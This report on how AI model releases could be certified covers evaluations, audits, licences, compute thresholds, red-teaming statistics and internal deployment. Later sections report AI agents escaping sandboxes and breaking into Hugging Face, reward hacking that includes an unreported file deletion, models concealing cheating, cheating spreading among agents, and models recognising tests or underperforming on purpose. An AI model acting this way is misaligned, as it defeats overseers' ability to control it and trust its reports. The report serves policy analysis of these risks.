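# Safety certification of AI model releases, open and closed

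## What it would mean to certify a model release

A release certificate for an artificial intelligence (AI) model would be a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a named model met stated safety criteria for a stated kind of release. Many ordinary products already need something similar. In the United States, a federally approved private body must certify any device that contains a radio transmitter, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST. Frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their day, can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, but the company that built such a model usually decides when it is safe enough for others to use.

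### Weights, and who holds them

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). The numbers in that arithmetic are the model's weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes weights as parameters that scale the signals passing between the network's neurons.

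The weights start out as random numbers. During training, the network guesses the next word of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After an enormous number of rounds, the network can write essays and computer code. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer ends up with a large file of numbers.

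Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights can run the model on their own hardware and train it further, including to remove its refusals. It therefore matters a great deal whether the developer releases the file. With a closed model, the file stays on servers the developer controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer can filter those requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, and the developer has no control over what happens to the copies.

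### From internal use to download

Open and closed are the ends of a range. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (people use the model on the developer's own site), cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that a fully open release includes the source code and training data along with the weights, whereas the developer of a downloadable model withholds some of these other parts. People tend to call both "open source". "Open-weight" fits both, and the weights matter most for safety.

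Developers often use new models internally before release, sometimes for months, to write code or run experiments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, points out that harm can arise from a model that no outsider ever uses. A certificate that applies only at release would not cover such harm.

The next stage of release is usually to a short list of partners. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security holes, to a group of organizations that would use it for defence. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the scheme, named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentioned more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available.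 By October it had expanded the scheme into three tiers of access, for which security teams could apply.

Partners used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API and three cloud services, so the release was both restricted and API-based. Who gets access is a separate question from what kind of access they get. A developer could instead give the weights to five chosen companies, and a certifier would have to treat that very differently from giving the same five API access.

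### Evaluation, audit, certificate, licence, disclosure

Suppose the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, wants to sell access through an API and also post the weights for download. Stability AI similarly offered its image generator Stable Diffusion both through a web application, DreamStudio, and as a file, according to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright in generative AI. Five different things might happen to Heron before its release, and they are easy to confuse.

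**An evaluation is a measurement.** Somebody gives Heron 100 hacking exercises and it solves 40. To decide from that score whether Heron is safe enough to release, someone has to set a limit and someone has to compare the score with it. Carnahan and Phelps make the same point about product testing in general. A test produces information about whether a product meets a requirement, and stating that the product meets it is a separate act.

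**An audit checks a company's claims.** Heron's developer reports that it ran the hacking exercises with all safeguards switched off. An auditor reads the logs and talks to the staff to find out whether that is true. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to also judge the company's systems and practices against outside standards, using non-public information. That comes close to certification, but an audit ends in a report, and the company can still release the model if the report is bad.

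An audit can be only loosely linked to a model's release. In December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged to the White House that they would each hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore hire an auditor and release a model before the audit is finished.

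The standards body ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Independence is the essential part of that definition. When a manufacturer gives the same assurance about its own product, Carnahan and Phelps call it a supplier's declaration of conformity. The closest AI equivalent of this declaration is the system card, in which a developer reports its own tests and safeguards when it releases a model.

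Many industries accept self-declaration. According to the NIST primer, it generally suits cases where a faulty product would do little damage, the law punishes sellers of faulty products, or faulty products can be removed from the market. A frontier model that could help someone attack a power grid does not meet the first condition. If the model can be downloaded, it also does not meet the third, because nobody can recall the copies.

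Under ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary standard for this field, the assurance a certificate conveys is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the wording. If a certified Heron causes harm, the certificate alone will not determine who pays.

**A licence is permission that the law requires.** If Heron needs one, releasing it without one is illegal, however safe it is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches such a rule, called "release gate regulation". Regulators would look at independent tests, then either authorize the release or send the company back for more tests, safeguards or training. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Senate, would require this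 kind of approval.

Licences and certificates can work together. For radio transmitters, a private body issues the certificate and federal rules require it. Independent certifiers also assess appliances for the Energy Star efficiency label, but that programme is voluntary. An AI scheme could work either way, so who should certify Heron is a separate question from whether its developer may skip certification.

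**A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information but lets the company decide whether to release the model.** California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is the standard American example. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they have chosen for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is putting the law into practice, describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the companies' claims. Heron's developer could comply fully without anyone outside the company agreeing that Heron was safe to release.

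### The parts of a certificate

Carnahan and Phelps describe a sequence that is much the same for toys and for management systems. It starts with an object and a set of requirements, followed by evidence, a decision on that evidence, and a published statement. Surveillance follows, which means repeating some of the checks to make sure the statement still holds. If it doesn't, the certifier needs a way to withdraw it. For Heron, almost every step differs between the API version and the download.

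| Part | Heron through the API | Heron as a download |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of the weights, together with the filters, monitoring and account checks around it | One file, which a digital fingerprint identifies, with nothing around it |
| Criteria | A novice using the service gets no serious help towards a biological weapon | The same limit, for a novice using a copy that someone has retrained to stop refusing |
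| Evidence | Attempts to get past the whole set of safeguards | Tests of the weights after examiners have tried to strip out the refusals |
| Decision | Yes, no, or yes for selected users only | Yes or no, before the file goes up |
| Publication | Names the version, the safeguards and the permitted users | Names the fingerprint and warns that altered copies fall outside the certificate |
| Withdrawal | The developer can restrict the service or shut it down | The developer can delete its own page; copies elsewhere keep running |

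The object being certified is harder to define for a model release than for a toaster. Certification programmes mostly serve mass-produced goods, where the worry is that later units will differ from the one tested in the laboratory. Copies of a weights file are identical, so that worry doesn't apply, but there are others. The developer can replace the weights or filters behind Heron's API without changing its name. The downloadable file stays the same, but anyone who has a copy can alter it and pass it on.

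Certification criteria can be too narrow. The NIST primer gives the example of a coffee pot standard that covers only the electrical safety of the cord. Meeting that standard doesn't tell a buyer whether the pot is safe, because the heating element could still be dangerous. The equivalent for Heron would be a certificate based only on chemistry questions when the model is also highly capable at hacking.

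The primer also favors performance requirements over design requirements. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure it must withstand and leaves the material to the maker, while a design standard might require copper of a given gauge. "The service must block questions about pathogens" is a design requirement. It makes some sense for Heron's API but none for the download, which has no service to do the blocking. A limit on how much Heron helps a novice is a performance requirement and can apply to both.

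Someone still has to choose the limit, and there is no agreed standard for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its practices often fit badly with established risk management. Without a shared standard, companies have published safety frameworks that each measure risk differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares twelve of these frameworks and finds capability thresholds in nine. On biology, OpenAI asked whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, while Microsoft's "high" level could depend on whether a model helps an expert with a doctorate. The same model could therefore pass one test and fail the other. A certifier would have to choose a limit and defend it to every developer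 it turned down.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. They expect some conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. A certificate for Heron's API could work the same way, expiring if the developer replaces a filter that the examiners relied on. Their proposal is for closed models, though, and they say that only part of it carries over to open-weight ones. Withdrawing the certificate for the download would warn people who had not yet fetched the file but do little about those who had, so nearly everything depends on the decision before release.

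### From GPT-2 to Mythos

The first well-known fight over a model release concerned GPT-2, a text generator that is tiny by present standards. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a small version first, then larger ones in May and August, and the complete model of 1.5 billion weights in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI set that timetable itself. Four years later, after ChatGPT had become a worldwide success, the company was advocating licences for powerful models, as CSIS recounts. Meanwhile, the European Union reworked its draft AI Act to cover generative models, and governments met for a first AI safety summit. The United States did not pass a federal licensing law. Companies wrote safety frameworks instead, and sixteen promised to do so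 at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

By 2025 the mood in Washington had turned against regulation, and the Trump administration was trying to stop US states from passing AI laws. The debate reopened in April 2026, when Anthropic said its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and a flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then spoke of an executive order under which future models with major security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". But the order President Trump signed in June set up a voluntary scheme.

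Developers still make most release decisions themselves. They choose the tests, set the thresholds and judge the results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes that regulators make these decisions, observes that even the research literature largely treats staged and restricted release as the developer's decision. The clearest exception is recent American practice. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cited two people saying that the White House had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, though an official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October, when Conner was writing, the administration had not published the framework behind it, so nobody outside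 could say what a model had to do to pass.

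## Which models and changes would need a certificate

If every AI model needed a certificate, examiners would spend their time on chess programs and music generators. Lawmakers have mostly narrowed the set of models they regulate by the amount of computation used in training. They have also considered the developer's revenue and the model's measured abilities, and in Europe an official can designate a model individually.

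### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for large language models in which every weight takes part in processing every piece of text:

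C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of weights (parameters), and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training run. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per weight to make a guess and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight, which gives the 6.

Suppose that the hypothetical Heron has 400 billion weights and trained on 40 trillion tokens:

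6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra safety duties. California's SB 53 targets companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*, an overview of American AI laws. Heron's training used nearly ten times the European threshold and 4% less than the Californian one.

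A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Heron would need about 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at half their peak speed. An inspector who doubted the developer's figure could compare the two results.

Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. With that margin, Heron's true total could be from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 12.5 × 10²⁵. A developer acting in good faith might not know whether its model was above or below 10²⁶.

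The total also depends on what developers count. The Commission wants them to include the compute they use to generate private training data, even for samples they throw away. They can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. In distillation, where one model, often a smaller one, learns from a "parent" model, they can also leave out the parent's training. A distilled version of Heron could therefore have much of Heron's skill but a small fraction of its official compute.

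The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. The big practical advantage of using compute is that developers know roughly how much a model will need before they start training it, because they have to reserve chips well in advance, whereas they can't test capability until there is a model to test. In the EU, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training ends.

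### The trouble with 10²⁶

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and adds that the figures include training after the first, text-predicting stage.

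Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A certification scheme with that threshold might have covered those two families but missed other models that also advanced the frontier. California's law is somewhat less exposed to this problem because it applies to companies, and a company needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer. A certificate applies to a single model, so a scheme would cover only the models that exceed the threshold themselves.

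A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time, as developers need less compute to reach the same capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates from models released between 2023 and 2025 that the compute needed to match a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Earlier work, mostly on older models, had found a factor of about 3. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the higher estimate depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, that used compute inefficiently, so later developers could match them with much less.

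Even the lower figure is a problem for lawmakers setting a compute threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations on the day the threshold comes into force. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer can reach the same capability with 10²⁵ operations after about two years. If it falls by a factor of 16 each year, a developer can do so after ten months.

Lowering the compute threshold would bring in efficient models along with many ordinary ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a fixed compute threshold, feared it could cover routine development while missing smaller models with worrying capabilities.

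The EU sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations of training compute, but a developer above it can try to show, with benchmark results or forecasts, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the developer, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models in its systemic-risk category, so releasing the weights for free does not remove these duties.

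Heron's filters would not take it out of the category either, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage a model's risk, not as grounds for exempting it. A certification scheme would need the same rule. Otherwise a developer could avoid examination by asserting that its safeguards work, which is one of the things the examiners are supposed to check.

### Revenue, ability and official choice

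California places additional transparency duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

A revenue threshold spares universities and small companies a lot of paperwork, but you can tell little about a model from its developer's revenue. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Heron's training run would cost about $108 million, which a startup could raise from investors before it had sold anything. If the startup then posted the weights, they would be as dangerous as if Google had posted them. Revenue is therefore a poor basis for deciding which models to examine, though a reasonable one for deciding how much of the examiner's bill a developer should pay.

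Measured ability is much closer to what a certifier cares about. The difficulty is choosing what to measure it against. The AI Act's standard is relative: a model has high-impact capabilities if they "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission expects that level to rise over time. A moving standard suits a regulator who wants to watch the newest and least understood systems. It suits a certifier less well, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen can still do so after three better models have come out. Defences may have improved in the meantime, but someone would have to check. A certificate scheme therefore needs some fixed levels of dangerous ability, whatever the rest of the field is doing. (The American federal scheme uses a classified benchmark to pick out its "covered frontier models".)

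Capability tests are also too expensive to run in full on every model just to learn which ones need them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits on AI development based on a simpler measurement, pretraining loss, along with other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

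Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. The effect can be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three older models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Test settings differed, so small gaps may mean little. Still, a certifier who relied on loss would have had no reason to re-examine 3.7 Sonnet.

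Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine measurements of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems it does.

The Commission can also designate a model as high-risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Designation would be one way to cover a distilled Heron. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

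Officials can designate a model only if they know it exists. Learning about a model a month late is a nuisance if it is closed, but may be too late to matter if its weights are open. Designation therefore works best as a backstop. A scheme could set its compute threshold low enough to include some harmless models, use a short capability test to exempt them, and leave officials to designate any dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

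### When a changed model is a new model

After the main training run, developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples), compress it or merge it with others. The Commission stopped trying to distinguish between all these versions. Its guidelines follow a model from the start of its large pretraining run and treat every later version made by the same developer as the same model, whether it was made before or after release. If the three Sonnet models came from one such run, they would count as one model.

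That works in the EU because the duty to assess risk is continuous, but it works less well for a certificate, which covers a named version examined at a particular time. A certifier needs a rule about which changes require a new examination, whether or not the changed model legally counts as new.

Some important changes don't alter the weights. Heron's developer could let it reason for an hour instead of a minute before it answers, or connect it to a tool that runs code. Heron's training compute would still be 9.6 × 10²⁵, but the model might finish tasks that it used to fail. The Commission partly allows for this by advising developers who contest a classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use and how much text they expect it to take in at once.

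A certificate could state the longest reasoning time and the set of tools that the examiners tested. The developer would have to return to the examiners before going beyond those limits. Stating limits would be pointless for the downloadable version, since users choose their own tools and can let the model run for as long as they can afford. Examiners would have to test that version with long reasoning times and a wide range of tools.

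Under the EU guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies another firm's model takes on a provider's duties if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the guidelines use whether the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Heron, that threshold is 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A firm that doesn't know Heron's compute and can't estimate it must instead use a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is roughly a tenth of that threshold.

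| Change to Heron | Operations added | Who answers for it under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer trains it further on coding tasks | 2 × 10²⁵ | The developer, since it is still the same model |
| Its developer lets it reason for longer | None | The developer, for the same reason |
| Another firm trains away its refusals with 100 million tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | The original developer, unless regulators judge the change significant |
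| Another firm trains it on 20 trillion more tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | The other firm, for its modification |

Someone certifying a downloadable model would worry most about training that removes its refusals, but this training takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to meet the one-third test. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test and says its approach may change.

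Its reasoning is still useful. It shifts duties to the modifier because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the model's risks. By the same logic, the original developer should foresee the small, cheap changes that people are bound to make. Certificates could follow that division. The certificate for Heron's download would have to account for cheap modifications, and a firm that made an expensive one would need its own certificate. But a compute test alone should not decide whether a modification needs a certificate, because a modest amount of training on specialized biological data might add a danger nobody had examined.

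Fine-tuning through an API falls in between, because the customer supplies the examples while the developer keeps the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. The developer is the obvious party for a certifier to hold responsible, since it can inspect the customer's examples and refuse to run the resulting model.

### Before anyone outside uses it

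Most of these rules are written for models that will be released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that plans to sell a model may have to notify the Commission during training, but this notification does not include an examination of the model.

Some of the most capable models may never reach the market. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic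 models, from August, September and November 2026. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If the rules required a certificate only at release, a company with doubts about such a model could avoid the examination by keeping it for internal use.

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models took information that helped them score higher on the test, according to the TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The immediate consequences were limited. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew where the attack came from, and OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging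 Face made the attack public.

The incident is a good reason to check models earlier, but requiring a certificate before internal deployment would not have prevented it, because OpenAI's staff were still running one of the tests needed to decide how safe the models were. A check on the test environment could have helped, covering how well it is sealed and who monitors it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitors its agents' internal work on its Codex platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. A certifier could inspect those arrangements before dangerous tests begin, even though there would be no results to judge yet.

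There is a separate case for requiring a certificate before internal deployment, when a model starts doing real work with access to the company's code and computers. Booth reports that OpenAI had shut down another internal deployment after the model escaped its sandbox, a software enclosure meant to isolate it from other systems. Anthropic had disclosed in April that an internal deployment of Mythos had gained unauthorized access. When Booth was writing, no law governed the security of internal deployments.

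The main objection is delay. Anthropic's three unreleased models date from a four-month period, and a certifier who took six weeks over each would hold up much of the company's research. Staff also find faults in a model by using it, so a strict rule could mean that less is known about the model when it is released. And testing is hard to separate from deployment, since an engineer who asks a new model to fix a real bug is doing some of both.

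A rule based on access might be easier to apply than one based on purpose. Staff could try a new model freely inside an environment that the certifier had approved. They would need a certificate before connecting it to the internet or the company's main systems, or letting it work unsupervised for long periods. Under this rule, the certifier would examine Heron once before it got those permissions, and again before customers could use it or anyone could download it.

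## The evidence that a model is safe enough to release

Before deciding on Heron, a certifier would want to know what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, how it behaves when it could gain by cheating, and how much it helps real people. Examiners can study each of these, but they need several methods because a very capable model may have strong safeguards, and one with poor safeguards may be too weak to do much harm.

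### Tests of dangerous ability

Examiners generally run these tests with the safeguards off, to find out what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed. In biology, they give the model expert-written questions about laboratory work and count the right answers. In cybersecurity, they give it software with known flaws and count how many it exploits. To test autonomous work, they give it a long task, such as fixing a large program, and check the result.

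A low score may only mean that the examiners didn't bring out the model's full ability. Models often do better with more time to reason, better instructions or extra tools, and an attacker may spend months finding out what works. METR compared twelve company safety frameworks and found that only seven dealt with this problem.

A high score can mislead too, because test tasks are tidier than real ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that METR's test tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which tends to involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

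An AI model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length is the time skilled people need. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best models' time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results for public models in November.

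The full title of that report adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This was already a problem in March, when METR's older set of tasks had become too easy for the best models. Cotra gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a certifier had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have told whether the model exceeded it.

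Part of the problem is that METR had few very long tasks and often had to estimate how long people would need for them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the method. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore much better for forecasting the field's progress than for judging a single model, which is what a certifier has to do.

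The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A certifier who treated every doubling as an equal step towards danger would misjudge some of them.

METR responded by adding much longer tasks and open-ended ones that no program can score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But models are improving at this too. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Such tasks are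 closer to real research, but a developer whose model fails can dispute a human judge's opinion more easily than a failed software test.

Harder tests also cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks*, a LessWrong post, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists do each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. A certifier would have to keep its tasks secret so that developers couldn't train on them, and replace any that leaked.

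### Three thousand failed attacks

Examiners test safeguards by leaving them all switched on, trying to get forbidden help, and measuring the share of attempts that succeed. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes these results for 54 models. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance of getting past those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

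Suppose examiners attack Heron's API 3,000 times and fail every time. The true success rate could be zero, or it could be so low that 3,000 attempts happened to miss. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which a clean run like this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives, for large *n*:

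p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For Heron the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If attackers make a million attempts on the released model, as many as 1,000 could succeed. To lower the bound to one success in a million, examiners would need three million failed attempts in a row.

Even that calculation is too favorable to Heron, because it assumes that the attempts are independent. If the examiners took 30 ideas and reworded each one 100 times, they have closer to 30 independent attempts than 3,000, and the bound rises to about 10%. Real attackers also adapt. They read a refusal, change the part that seems to have caused it and try again, so their hundredth attempt is better than their first. When one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it, and its success rate may stay close to 100% until the developer blocks it.

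Gray Swan's public contests show how widely attackers' success varies. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages worked. Only 0.3% worked against the hardest model to break. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average, and if every message had even a 0.3% chance of working, someone who sent that many would have had about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet only 1,179 people ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the rest probably gave up after a few messages, but skill must matter a great deal. If ten examiners fail to break Heron, it may be because they lack that skill.

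Examiners must also decide what counts as a successful attack. If a model breaks its rules but gets the science wrong, its safeguard has failed but the answer helps nobody. An attacker can also split a dangerous project into twenty innocent questions and get a proper answer to each, and the examiners would count no successes.

### Tempting a model to cheat

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools, may cheat or do damage even when its user is honest and no one is attacking it. To measure this, examiners give the agent an ordinary job, leave a forbidden shortcut available and record how often the agent takes it. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because training rewards a model for passing a check, and the model can learn to pass without doing the work.

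Gray Swan ran this test on 20 models. It used 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

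GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest rates, but that two closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, cheated even more often. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a company's past models are a poor guide to how its next one will behave.

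Gray Swan's figure for each model is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model could score 0.8% by cheating very rarely in all of them, or by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. A bank that planned to use the model for the kind of work in that one scenario would care about the difference. A certificate should therefore be based on the results for each scenario and limit the cheating rate in the worst one.

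Cheating is also hard to spot, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable (Efroni, 2026, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*). That benchmark plants shortcuts that a program can detect, so counting the cheating needs no judge, but an agent may find a shortcut nobody planted. Asking the agent doesn't help much either. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

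Tests of a single agent may miss cheating that spreads through a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. On new problems, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If Heron's developer expects customers to run it in teams, examiners should test it that way.

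It is less clear how well small cheats predict large ones. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, sums up the case for taking small cheats seriously, and some evidence supports it. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But nobody can yet estimate the chance of sabotage from a 4% cheating rate on office chores, so a certifier shouldn't claim to have such an estimate.

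### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may behave better in a safety test than in real use because it may recognise the test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. Something similar can happen with an AI model without anyone programming it. Test scenarios tend to share features, such as invented company names, unusually neat files and an obvious opportunity to misbehave. Models' training data includes a great deal about AI testing, and training has rewarded them for behaving well when they were being graded.

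Suppose Heron correctly identifies 90% of test scenarios as tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 10% of the scenarios it classifies as real work. Its measured cheating rate will be 1%, but its rate in use, where nearly every task is real work, will be close to 10%. Running the test a thousand more times won't reveal the problem and will only make the examiners more confident in the 1% figure.

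The same ability can spoil tests of dangerous capability, where a model might do badly on purpose. METR looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning and helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The AI system also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. Both checks depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and the first works only while a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers.

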